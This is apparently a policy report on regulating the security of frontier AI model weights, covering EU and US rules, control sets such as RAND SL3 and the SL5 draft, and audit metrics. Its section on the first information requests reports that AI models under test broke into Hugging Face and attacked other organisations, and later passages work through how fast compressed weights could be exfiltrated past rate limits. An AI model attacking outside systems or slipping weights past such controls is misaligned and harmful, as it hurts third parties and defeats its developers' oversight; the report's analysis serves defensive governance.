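The Code is stricter about testing what a model can do than about reviewing security. By default, outside evaluators test the model's capabilities, with limited exceptions, and a developer that goes without them has to justify it. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as three years of relevant work, and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It sets no comparable terms for security reviewers. An auditor could reasonably use the evaluation rules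 as a starting point, although 20 days would be short for imitating a patient attacker.

Developers report all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must describe the Security Goal, the measures, and how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with standards or guidance such as RAND's 2024 report on weights. Developers must also attach any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The reference to RAND is the closest the Code comes to naming a benchmark, but the Code requires only a comparison and sets no required security level.

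The timing is less helpful, because the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, when the weights have already existed for weeks or months. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later, and the interim version doesn't have to include the description of security.

Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip an update if the model itself hasn't changed. A company could copy the same weights to several new data centres between updates. It would have to report this only if the copying materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable, so the latest report may not describe the current security.

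### What access can the Commission demand?

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

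The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the details of evaluations. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to any level of access that employees have. The developer can't impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of the developer and have their own security procedures.

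This is enough access for serious security testing, such as using an employee's permissions to try to copy a file to an unmanaged machine. But the regulation is about evaluating models and contains no procedure for testing security. Its list of examples includes hosting infrastructure but not staff vetting, the training cluster or the building's locks. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for more, though a developer might argue that a visit to its data centre is not access to a model.

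The regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' access, to keep an evaluation confidential. The developer would also need those logs to notice someone misusing an evaluator's account. The regulation limits this power to what the evaluation needs, but a later auditor may still find a gap in the records. The evaluators should therefore keep a sealed record of who had access and when, so that nobody can pass off an intrusion as part of the official evaluation.

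Evaluators who hold model weights also become targets for attackers. The regulation requires them to maintain "appropriate security protocols", but this requirement and the duty it helps to enforce are equally vague.

### Fines

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The fuller text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same maximum for a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation.

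The Commission can prove that a company refused it access much more easily than it can prove that the company's security was inadequate. To fine a company for inadequate security, it would have to establish what level of security was adequate and show that the company intentionally or negligently fell short of it. In the early years, fines for withholding evidence may therefore be a more credible threat than fines for poor security. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures on preliminary evidence of a breach, including keeping a model off the market.

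The Commission plans to begin enforcement with "technical compliance dialogues" between the AI Office and developers rather than fines, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These dialogues may improve security faster than litigation would, but they are private, so outsiders learn little from them. The office is also short of staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's security chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and Christoph describes the unit responsible for these models as small.

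### The first requests for information

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026.

Reports differ on which companies received which requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described requests to leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies. Euractiv also reported a large number of requests about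 copyright. A plausible explanation is that many companies were asked about training data and copyright, and only the largest were asked about security. The security duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and the chairs of the Code's security chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have such a model.

We therefore cannot conclude that the EU has examined the security of 30 AI developers. The heading "cybersecurity" is also too broad to show whether the Commission asked about theft of weights. Virkkunen later told journalists that the requests to the largest companies covered their safeguards, their use of outside experts to test models, and how they monitor models after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had replied, and the AI Office was studying the answers.

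The follow-up instead concerned tests that summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's had attacked three other organisations. The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Press accounts disagree on when it asked. ECO dates the questions to Friday 6 November, while Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, dates them to October.

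Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. An auditor therefore has good reason not to treat the number of incidents a developer reports as the number that happened.

The Commission's October requests formally asked only for information, although some headlines, including those of Constantin's (2026) *'AI must remain under human direction'* and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called them an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January, while a spokesperson said that it was still assessing the replies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had neither found a breach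 nor imposed a penalty.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies, because the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said that the rules don't apply during tests, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This argument works for a model that attacks a European website, but is harder to apply to theft. If someone copied an unreleased model from a data centre in Texas, the effect on the EU market might come months later or be impossible to trace. On the official's reading, the Act could begin to apply only after the theft.

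### The United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". They must also describe how they take account of national, international and industry standards. The law doesn't specify which standards to follow or set a minimum level of protection.

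A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the published promises some force, but also makes vague promises safer than precise ones. A company that promises "no more than 50 people can copy the weights" breaches its framework when it gives a fifty-first person that ability, while a breach of "we restrict access to weights" is hard to prove. Developers can redact passages to protect their security, provided that they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version, which an auditor should request, for five years.

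Under the law's reporting rule, theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this rule. The state's incident reports therefore can't show how often weights are stolen.

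New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois requires more than disclosure. From 1 January 2027, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to safeguard weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The Act also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor who checked only how weights could be stolen would miss the duty to safeguard them against tampering.

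The 2025 version of California bill SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and the 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register can help customers find an auditor, but it doesn't set the level of security the auditor should require.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address theft, tampering, and risks from insiders and suppliers, and build on existing government standards. It applies through contracts, so its reach depends on which companies want to sell to the department. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and no regulator can fine a company solely for departing from it.

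### What is left for the auditor

The EU rules and the two US disclosure laws compare as follows.

| Rule | Attacker | Standard | Metric | Inspection method | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | None named | None yet; a harmonised standard may follow | None | None for security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer chooses, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders | A list of measures; RAND's report as a point of comparison | A few, such as 256-bit encryption and six-monthly access checks | Outside reviews in some cases; "frequent" red-teaming | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
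| EU regulation on evaluations | None named | None | None | Access to weights, code and hosting, but no test procedure | The Act's fines, for refusing access |
| California, SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | The developer explains which it uses | None | None for security | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | None | None for security | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

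An auditor has to start by describing the attacker. Under the EU Code, that means making the developer's Security Goal specific enough to test. For example, "insider threats" could become "a senior engineer with legitimate access to one training cluster, working alone for three months". If the developer rejects that description, the disagreement is worth reporting because it shows how far the Security Goal extends.

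The auditor then needs a pass mark for each measure that matters. Suppose a developer has cut the number of people who can copy its weights from 900 to 600. This limits access, as called for in the Code, so an auditor who checks only whether a limit exists would have to approve it. An auditor who had decided in advance that a company could reasonably monitor at most 100 people would reject it. The law doesn't set this threshold, so the auditor has to publish it, and the reason for it, with the result.

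The auditor also chooses the procedure, including which systems to examine, how long to spend and how to select samples. A review of documents would satisfy most of these laws. The EU's powers of access would allow a much more demanding examination, but only when the Commission itself decides to evaluate a model. A private auditor gets only the access its contract provides, and should negotiate that access before accepting the job.

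Two competent auditors could make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same company, both defensible under the word "adequate". Developers who pay for their own audits would then have a reason to hire the more lenient auditor. A common standard would remove much of the auditors' discretion, if it were written for the attackers AI developers face.

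## Which security standard should a developer be held to?

A regulator who wants every auditor to apply the same standard can adopt a general security standard or one of the newer control sets for AI developers. Auditors already know how to apply the general standards, but they weren't written with model weights in mind. The AI-specific sets address the risks more directly, but most of them are new or unfinished.

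### Three ways to write a requirement

A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure a company must take. The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, on every network link between a developer's sites. If attackers find a flaw in one device, the other still protects the traffic. An inspector can check this by looking at the equipment. But a developer could install both devices and still lose its weights through a route the standard doesn't cover, and the requirements will go out of date as attackers improve.

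An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. One example is "Prevent the exfiltration of information", from the US government's main catalogue of security controls. Companies can respond to new attacks without waiting for a regulator to rewrite the rules. But compliance is hard to verify, because thefts can stay hidden for years and a lack of known thefts is therefore weak evidence of security.

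A risk-informed requirement bases security measures on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, so a start-up with a small model doesn't have to pay for a frontier developer's defences. But the result depends heavily on who assesses the risk. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers do most of this assessment themselves, and one that underestimates its attackers will conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it needs less protection than it does.

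In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US compliance regimes and drew on them to sketch three regimes for AI developers. They also considered a fourth option without binding standards.

| Option | Type of requirement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All three types, including goals for protection against states | High | High | High |
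| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Prescriptive and risk-informed, in three tiers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Probably prescriptive, with some flexibility | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company chooses | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. They depend on both the type of requirement and who has to take part. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry body to keep its requirements lenient so that companies will join, and they think overly strict rules for federal suppliers could put developers off government work. A government can demand more if its rules are mandatory, but every developer of a high-risk model then bears the cost, which could slow innovation and keep small firms out.

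Only the government-enforced option combines all three types, and they are worth combining. Nobody can tell whether the list of controls is long enough without a stated outcome, such as withstanding a particular class of attacker, and inspectors need the list because they would otherwise have little to check. The risk assessment determines which developers have to meet the strictest rules.

### What the general standards certify

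ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor that it identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The company decides which part of its business the certificate covers, so a developer could hold a valid certificate that covers its public chat service but not its training cluster. A company can also leave out controls from the standard's annex if it justifies the omission.

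In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and includes the test results. But the provider describes its own system and chooses the controls that the accountants test. Customers mostly use these reports to check that a provider is looking after their data, and the reports may barely cover a developer's own weights.

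Tables that match one standard against another can hide this gap. myctrl.tools' *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration* links a control against data leaving a company to SOC 2, ISO 27002 (the companion guide to ISO/IEC 27001) and several other standards. The table shows only that these documents deal with the same subject, so it would not support a developer's claim that its SOC 2 report covers theft of weights. A filter that stops staff from emailing customer records might satisfy the accountant doing a SOC 2 audit, but it would not stop a file of several terabytes from leaving a training cluster.

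NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use, goes into much more detail. It contains hundreds of controls in families such as access control and personnel security, and many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. No organisation needs all of them, so NIST publishes three control baselines, each a set of controls for one class of system. The moderate baseline is for systems whose failure would cause serious harm, and the high baseline is for those where the harm would be severe or catastrophic.

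FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, builds on this catalogue. Its High baseline includes a control on preventing exfiltration, according to ATO Pathways' *SC-7.10*, whereas NIST's moderate baseline omits it. FedRAMP fills in only some of the blanks. For example, FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* gives no values or extra guidance for a control on managing network capacity during an attack.

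The Defense Department's Impact Level 6 applies to cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for the draft SL5 standard, describes it as FedRAMP High plus three sets of rules, each overriding the ones before it where they conflict. Of the general standards here, Impact Level 6 is the most relevant to espionage by foreign states.

A government authorisation covers only a particular cloud service and the government data on it. A developer could run a copy of its model for the Defense Department at Impact Level 6, keep the same weights on ordinary commercial servers for everyone else, and train the next model on a cluster that no government assessor has visited. A thief would presumably target the commercial servers. None of the general standards specifically addresses model weights.

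### Following one control through an overlay

A control overlay is a list of additions and changes to a baseline. Its writers can fill in a control's blanks, change its wording or explain how it applies to a particular kind of system. For example, NIST and the SL5 Task Force have both adapted the control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", for AI, with very different results.

The original text of SP 800-53 requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets itself. In the accompanying discussion, NIST suggests techniques such as watching for unusual volumes of traffic, looking for data hidden inside other files, and disconnecting network links when nobody needs them. An organisation can choose among these, so two companies can satisfy the control in different ways.

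In an outline for its first AI overlay, NIST (2026) left both parts of the requirement unchanged and rewrote only the discussion. The overlay is for organisations that use predictive AI, and the outline covers two cases, forecasting when machinery needs repair and screening job applicants. NIST therefore concentrates on attackers who query a model until they obtain its training data or other details that would help them attack it. It suggests testing for this as often as the sensitivity of the data requires.

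NIST also assumes that exfiltration may matter less during development and training than after deployment. This is reasonable for a company that uses AI to predict pump failures, but it would be a poor assumption for a frontier developer, whose late checkpoints can be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

Thiergart and colleagues designed a physical barrier based on the same control. The most sensitive weights stay inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single building, and hardware at its edge caps how much data can leave. The cap would slow even an undetected theft, but it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

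A low cap also restricts ordinary work, so the draft suggests ways to send out less data. The developer could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. It could also have the model write a high-level plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside carry it out. The draft lists the size of the cap as an open question and lets developers choose how often to test.

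A "satisfied" mark for SC-7(10) in an audit report could therefore refer to an email filter, a test for leaks of training data or a physical cap on outgoing traffic. The auditor should record which overlay the developer used and how it filled in the control's blanks.

Filling in blanks can also make a control much easier to inspect. In the original catalogue, SC-7(21) requires an organisation to isolate the components that support certain functions, but the organisation defines both the components and the functions. The SL5 draft specifies Weight Enclaves as the components, and the functions include training, running and fine-tuning the model. An inspector can then look for machines outside an enclave that have direct access to the protected weights, and finding even one would be a clear failure.

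Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay partly because many high-security organisations already use SP 800-53, and partly because the format shows what SL5 adds to existing rules. However, an overlay relies on the underlying controls already being in place. A developer that adopted only the additions might have hardware limits on its outgoing data but no reliable process for closing former staff accounts.

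### Controls against criminals and controls against states

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, comes closest to a ready-made set of rules for protecting model weights. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to defend against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack routes, and RAND intends developers to phase them in within six to 12 months.

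In the scores RAND published in 2024, this class of attacker had at least a 40% chance of success on only 19 of 38 routes, so the 2026 list of 31 routes must be based on a broader definition of feasibility or new estimates. An auditor should therefore work from the 2026 list rather than try to reconstruct it from the earlier scores.

"SL3" can now refer to a class of attacker, RAND's 2024 list of minimum measures, or RAND's new set of 262 controls. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* described the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 before RAND published the new set, so that comparison can't have been based on it.

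The timetable is short enough for a regulator to use. A developer that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. This is too late for the start of Illinois's duty to safeguard weights on 1 January 2027, but in time for the first yearly audits in 2028. The short timetable probably also limits what the set can include, since developers can't redesign their chips or build a new secure data centre in a year.

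The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare, and leaves out most of the other controls that SL5 would require. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6.

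A developer that followed the draft would work very differently from a typical software company:

- **Networks.** Researchers work on a network with no outside connections. Inside the Weight Enclaves, machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Enclaves in different buildings can't share a network, so any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted drives.
- **Buildings.** Secure areas have interlocking doors and generally no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. At least two people with the highest level of company clearance must be present at all times. Metal enclosures around the most sensitive machines reduce stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.
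- **Chips.** AI chips must be able to refuse the host computer access to their memory, and must run only signed code. Developers have to negotiate these features with manufacturers before the chip design is final.
- **Staff.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. The company repeats its background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.
- **Incoming data.** Training data and other outside material wait in a separate staging area until they pass automated screening. People review at least a sample of what the software flags.

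Some of this may prove unworkable. Developers that train one model across several distant sites constantly exchange data between those sites, and the draft concedes that its limits may make such training infeasible. It also acknowledges gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers don't claim to stop physical attacks.

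A developer could comply with the draft's rule on incoming data without being secure. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't reliably catch data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. A developer could screen every file as required and still train on material that a state had tampered with. The draft asks developers to invest in better detection, which is sensible but gives an auditor nothing to test in the meantime.

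The draft's biggest restriction is that it supports only internal use of the models inside the SL5 network, which has no components that the public can reach. This fits the draft's main purpose of protecting a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. But a regulator who applied the draft to a model behind a public service would, in effect, be ordering the developer to shut down the service or move the model elsewhere.

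The online tool for SL5 also lets users add assumptions such as "AI as Insider Threat" and "Distrust Construction Firms", although two of its four options are still placeholders. This could become useful to a regulator, who could choose assumptions openly and see which controls follow from them.

### Broader sets from NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance

NIST's overlays could eventually have more official authority than either RAND's set or the SL5 draft. NIST plans five reports: an overview, then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The volume on AI developers is the important one for securing model weights. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two reports by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

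In October 2026 the project's web page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline, but the project's name had changed from COSAiS to COSIS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the former name, so anyone searching for them may need both names.

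The January outline contains 11 worked examples of controls and proposes 48 more. Each example lists the stage of a model's life when the control applies and the types of attack it addresses. Some of the changes would also be useful to developers. For instance, NIST extends the principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access they need, to AI agents and automated training pipelines. It suggests giving each agent and pipeline a separate identity, so that investigators can tell which one opened a file.

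A more worrying problem is that NIST assumes an organisation has classed its AI systems as moderate-impact and already applies the moderate baseline. If a stolen model could help someone cause mass casualties, NIST's own categories would class the system as high-impact, because the harm would be catastrophic. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may revise it, so a regulator planning to adopt the developer volume should press for the high baseline now.

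The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published a complete set of controls, the AI Controls Matrix. The association's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 domains, from auditing to the management of staff devices. It requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and again after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

The matrix covers much more than theft. Its guidance on planning audits lists model bias and breaches of privacy law alongside data breaches and attacks on models, and advises developers to concentrate on areas like training data quality, robustness and ethics. This breadth is useful to a customer who wants one document about a supplier, but a regulator concerned with weights could receive a long, favourable report with very little about security against spies. The guidance also calls for assessors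 who are independent of the teams that build and run the system, which could arguably include the developer's own internal auditors.

Two other guides are useful supplements. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, identifies the SP 800-53 controls that AI affects and provides interview questions and answers for assessors. It covers the operating environment, software platform, model and data separately, because the same control may need different checks in each. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, many of which buy their models from others. The Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) has published a guide to tailoring controls for AI systems from acquisition to disposal.

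### Comparing the AI-specific sets

| Set | Attacker assumed | Assets covered | Number of controls | Test procedures | Who can certify | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | Model weights | 262 | None mentioned in RAND's announcement | Nobody named in the announcement | Research report, August 2026 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Weights, research, software, model inputs and outputs | 43, mainly those with long lead times | None, apart from a few points to check on new chips | For buildings, the developer's own security chief or site manager | Draft 0.1, March 2026, updated in June |
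| NIST, overlays | None named; controls linked to types of attack | In the first overlay, predictive models and their data | 11 drafted and 48 proposed for the first overlay | Brief suggestions only | Not specified | Outline, January 2026; developer volume still to come |
| Cloud Security Alliance, AI Controls Matrix | No single attacker; a broad list of risks | Models, training data and the systems that run them | Not comparable; 18 domains | General guidance on running an audit | Independent assessors, at least yearly | Version 1.1; guidelines for model providers, June 2026 |

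Test procedures are the main thing missing. The SL5 draft calls for developers to test a sample of new AI chips, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code, but it doesn't specify a sample size. NIST publishes assessment procedures for the original SP 800-53 controls, which auditors could use as a starting point for RAND's set and the SL5 draft. They would still have to write new tests for the controls the overlays add, which are the reason to use an AI-specific set.

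The number of controls in a standard doesn't indicate how strong it is. RAND's SL3 set has six times as many controls as the SL5 draft, even though the SL5 draft assumes an attacker with up to a thousand times the budget. This is partly because the SL5 draft leaves out most of the quicker measures. Individual controls also differ greatly. Ten of the 43 in the SL5 draft mainly direct developers to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, while another limits how fast anyone can move weights out of a building.

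The wording also matters. A separate RAND list includes the item "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only", which doesn't limit how many people a company may authorise.

### What a regulator gains and loses

For now, a general certificate is the easiest to require. A regulator could ask every developer for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type 2 report and expect to find plenty of qualified auditors. The results would be only roughly comparable, since companies choose what the audit covers. The regulator could fix much of this by requiring audits to cover every system that holds a copy of the weights, along with research servers and rented chips.

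A regulator that required ISO/IEC 27001 certification would not be tying its standard to a particular attacker. A certificate with the right scope shows that a developer manages its security in an orderly way, which is useful to know, but a well-organised company can still be an easy target for an intelligence agency. FedRAMP High and Impact Level 6 are more demanding, but they would cover only the government service, and a regulator in Europe could hardly make its developers seek authorisation from the US Defense Department.

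RAND's SL3 set is the best available standard specific to model weights. It addresses criminals and disgruntled staff, who threaten every developer, including those of no interest to a foreign state, and developers could realistically meet it within a year. The set would not protect against serious state operations, and the regulator would have to find or write test procedures. Because the set is meant to protect weights, the regulator would also need separate rules if it wanted to cover tampering and research know-how.

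A legal minimum tends to become the target, so developers that need much stronger protection might stop at SL3 because the law requires nothing more. To reduce this risk, the law should also require protection against a named attacker wherever a model's theft would be especially dangerous. Neither of the two control sets is adequate for SL4, which Anthropic recommends for the industry's most dangerous models. The regulator could instead use RAND's 2024 list for that level, although the experts behind it disagreed about what it should contain.

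Making the SL5 draft compulsory now would be a mistake. Much of it is missing, some of the hardware doesn't exist, and the draft leaves open whether a developer's certification of its own buildings gives meaningful assurance. But it is already useful for decisions that are expensive to reverse. Before a developer signs a contract for a new data centre, a regulator could ask whether the building could later meet the SL5 requirements and, if not, what would need to change. The developer would lose little by answering, and might avoid rebuilding the site in 2029.

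Waiting for NIST would give the regulator an official text, but the delay could easily last beyond 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is available now and covers a wide range of risks, but it lacks a clear focus on theft. Some other publications shouldn't become legal standards at all. For instance, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers practical steps for reducing risk and is explicitly not meant to replace compliance frameworks.

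The law could specify only the attacker and the outcome, leaving these lists to the regulator's guidance, which would name one control set as the normal way to comply. Developers could replace a control if they showed that the same attacker would still fail, and the auditor should list every substitution in the report. When NIST publishes its developer volume, the regulator could adopt it without a change in the law, provided NIST no longer treats the theft of a frontier model as a moderate loss.

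## Which numbers carry information about security?

The share of controls a developer meets is a poor guide to whether somebody could steal the weights, though it is the easiest number to report under any control set. An auditor learns more by counting the ways to reach the weights and measuring how fast somebody could copy them out of the developer's systems.

### Types of measure

NIST's current *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) sorts measures into four types. Implementation measures track whether controls are in place, and effectiveness measures track whether they work. Efficiency measures cover speed, such as how soon staff learn of a problem and fix it. Impact measures cover security's effects on the organisation, including costs, fines and public trust.

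The guide's "impact" type needs some adjustment for a regulator. Its general example is the share of the budget spent on security, but a developer can spend a lot and still lose its weights. The public cares more about what was stolen or leaked, so the table below uses "outcome" instead of "impact".

| Type | Examples for model weights | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Number of people and services able to read the weights; number of stored copies | Counting only the names on the access list |
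| Effectiveness | Share of accesses that a second person approved; share of planted test transfers that the system blocked | Reading the policy instead of the logs |
| Efficiency | Time to revoke access after somebody leaves; time to detect a planted test transfer | Reporting only the average |
| Outcome | Confirmed cases of unauthorised access; share of the weights that left before staff stopped the transfer | Treating no known thefts as no thefts |

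An auditor counting who has access to the weights should include every person and service that could get a readable copy without somebody else's approval. An access list may name only 20 people while 40 administrators can add themselves to it, and backup software may read the same files every night. It also helps to split the count by what people can do. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 can make copies.

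Percentages can hide the cases that matter. Schroeder and colleagues give an example of a sound measurement in which 98% of authorised accounts belong to current employees and 2% to former ones. In a company with 600 such accounts, 12 former employees could still log in. Averages have the same problem. If a developer closes 99 accounts within an hour and forgets the hundredth for a year, the average is about 89 hours, which is not close to the actual delay for any account. The auditor should ask for the median and the longest delay.

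An auditor can measure detection time by creating a file of random data about as large as the weights, starting to send it out of the network, and recording when somebody notices and when the transfer stops. The test has to include slow transfers, because a sudden jump in traffic is much easier to spot. RAND's list for SL4 includes software that continually tries to copy itself out of the protected area. From SL3 upwards, RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, with an alarm that goes off when somebody opens it, although many of its experts thought such traps ineffective.

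A perfect score in a few tests is weaker evidence than it looks. If staff catch ten out of ten test transfers, the auditor can be 95% confident only that they would catch at least 74% of similar ones, and a state's methods may be very different from those tested.

### Copying time, worked through

Copying time is the size of the weights file divided by the rate at which data is allowed to leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Copying it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits a second, and 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit a second.

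*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a limit that would still allow backups but slow copying enough for staff to detect and stop a theft. The detection scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is also meant to slow theft, extending the time a covert theft takes from minutes and hours to days and years.

The 93-day figure is correct only if the thief has just one route for getting the file out, can't compress it and can't get around the limit. Each of these assumptions can be wrong.

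A second link of the same speed halves the time, and a forgotten 10-gigabit maintenance line brings it back to 13 minutes, so the auditor has to add up every channel. RAND's examples for SL3 show how quickly small allowances accumulate. A researcher with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month could take 12 gigabytes a year, or 1.2% of a one-terabyte model. With fifty such accounts, RAND's example of a hard limit on their number, the total could reach 600 gigabytes, or 60%. RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1% a year, which a single researcher using the full quota would exceed.

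Compression matters even more. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, because models still work decently at that precision. For a further margin, it recommends treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka suggesting that a thief who can retrain the model afterwards could manage with about 1 bit per weight.

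| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 5% of the full file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file, 8 bits per weight | 13 minutes | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4 bits per weight | 7 minutes | 46 days | 10 years |
| 1 bit per weight | 100 seconds | 12 days | 2.5 years |
| A tenth of the full file, RAND's margin | 80 seconds | 9 days | 2 years |

The last column uses RAND's example limit for SL4. For this model, the limit is about 13 kilobits a second, or roughly 260 words of uncompressed English, shared among everyone the site serves. That is too little for a popular public service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a partial solution. Text compresses far better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can set a lower limit. In the most restrictive version, a weaker model outside the site writes the full reply, and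 the strongest model sends out only a few bits at a time in answer to the weaker model's questions.

The remaining assumption is that nobody can bypass the limit. An administrator can change a software setting, so RAND requires hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for example a cable that cannot carry more. Somebody could still bypass either kind of limit by carrying data out on a drive. RAND's list for SL5 covers this by counting every form of communication, and it allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network. For a one-terabyte model, that is 12 times the SL4 rate. SL5 also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves, so an auditor who compared only the two rates would wrongly conclude that the SL5 rule is weaker overall.

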